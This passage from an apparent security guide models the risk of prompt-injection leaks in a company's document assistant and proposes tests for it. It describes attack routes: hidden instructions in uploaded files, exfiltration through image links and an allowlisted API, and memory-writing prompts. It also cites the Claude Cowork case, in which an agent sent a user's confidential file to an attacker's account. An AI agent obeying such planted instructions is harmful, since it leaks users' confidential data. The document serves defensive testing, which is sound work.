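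Planted text can persist for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of the web pages where they had found injections, and 65.8% of the copies from a year earlier already contained one. Instructions can also persist in an assistant's memory. Microsoft describes links that open an assistant with a prefilled prompt that can write an instruction to its memory.

The 70% figure assumes that the queries are independent, which is doubtful. The chunk has the same wording every time, so a model that ignores it once will probably ignore it again. In the extreme case, 5% of hostile instructions always work and 95% never do. The model still follows hostile instructions at an average rate of 0.05, but the chance of a leak over 100 queries is then only about 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%, because repeating an instruction that never works doesn't make a leak more likely.

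Real values probably lie between the independent and dependent cases. In the Gray Swan tests of Claude Opus 4.5, repeated attacks succeeded less often than the independence formula predicted. Retrieval isn't independent either, since ten buyers may ask almost the same question about pumps in one week, but then nobody may ask it again for a month. A model update can also change the obedience rate for every later query. It makes sense to treat the 70% as one scenario and calculate the dependent case alongside it.

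**The outgoing channel.** So far, the calculation has assumed that the leaked data can always leave. If c is the probability that it can, the full formula for n queries is

0.9 × (1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.05 × c)ⁿ).

When c is 0, the result is 0 for any number of queries, even if the model obeys every time and the queries aren't independent. Closing the only outgoing channel therefore stops the leak whatever the other values are, which no improvement in the model can guarantee.

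Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allowed network requests only to listed domains, which included Anthropic's own API, the service programs use to access its models. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026), a user uploads a Word document with a hidden instruction, and the agent sends one of the user's confidential files through that API to the attacker's Anthropic account without needing anyone's approval.

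*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) traces the problem to the allowlisted domain. The domain was genuine but the account belonged to the attacker, so a control would have had to check both. PromptArmor first used Claude Haiku, a small model, and then extracted customer records through the same flaw with Claude Opus 4.5, which is known to resist injection better. When PromptArmor published, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but had not fixed it.

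We can compare a leak with a false answer in the same way. Suppose the supplier's quotation gives a false delivery time. Using invented numbers again, the probabilities of extraction and retrieval stay at 0.9 and 0.3, the model repeats the claim with probability 0.9, and a buyer accepts it without checking with probability 0.5. The chance per query that a buyer accepts the false delivery time is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 12%, which is nine times the chance of the leak and stays the same if the outgoing channel is closed.

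To rank the two paths, the company also has to estimate the harm each could do. A late pump may do less harm than a leaked price list. If two paths have similar scores, the company shouldn't rank one above the other on that basis, because a change in one guessed probability could reverse the order.

### Testing the links and the whole path

A company can replace some of the invented numbers with measurements by testing its own application. The tests require a separate copy of the system and made-up confidential data. The test files contain a unique phrase that is easy to find and, if needed, a harmless instruction, such as to add that phrase to the answer.

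| Link | Test | What to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | Upload files with different phrases in the body, a footer, a comment and a hidden layer | Which phrases reach the extracted text |
| Retrieval | Run a sample of employees' real questions | How often the test chunk enters the context |
| Obedience | Put the chunk directly into the context, with several wordings and many repeats | Whether the model obeys, ignores it, warns about it or fails |
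| Outgoing channel | Replace the model's answer with fixed text containing an image and a link to a server the team controls | Any request that reaches the server, and when |
| Approval | Leave the approval request unanswered | Any edit or network request that happens anyway |
| Removal | Delete the test file | Every store that still contains the phrase |

Khodayari and colleagues' experiment is a useful template for the obedience test. They kept the task the same, changed only the format and the model, and recorded obedience, detection and errors separately. Recording errors separately prevents a team from counting a model's crash on a long document as a successful defence.

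A few attempts give little information about a rare event. If a model follows a malicious instruction 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts will produce no success about 36% of the time. Even after 300 attempts without a success, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. The team should spread its attempts over many wordings, because 300 repeats of a weak instruction mostly test that instruction.

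Testing the outgoing channel requires fewer repeats. The team replaces the model's answer with fixed text, assumes the attack has already succeeded, and checks whether ordinary software stops the data. It should repeat the test in each browser and phone app, and include redirects, link previews, answers that appear while the model is still writing, and every tool that can reach the network. The approval test would have revealed Notion's fault, since the request for the image arrived while the warning was on screen.

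Separate tests can miss faults that appear only when the parts work together. In a full test, one person uploads the file through the portal with a supplier's account. Another later logs in as a buyer and asks normal questions, while the team monitors the answer, the citations and the team's own server. The buyer shouldn't know which file is hostile, or they may check sources more carefully than usual. If the attack is meant to produce a false answer, the test runs until the buyer has decided which pumps to order.

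If each query has a 1.35% chance of causing a leak, 50 full runs with fresh uploads would produce no leak about half the time, so a clean result from a small full test can't replace the separate tests. But if 100 such runs produced five leaks, the estimate would be in doubt, because a 1.35% rate would produce five or more only about 1% of the time. The team would then look for links that depend on each other, or for a route missing from the map.

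The team should repeat the affected tests whenever someone changes the parser, the model, the list of allowed domains or the tools, or adds a new source of text. PromptArmor's tests of Slack AI covered messages, but within days Slack AI could also read a source of text that the tests had not covered.
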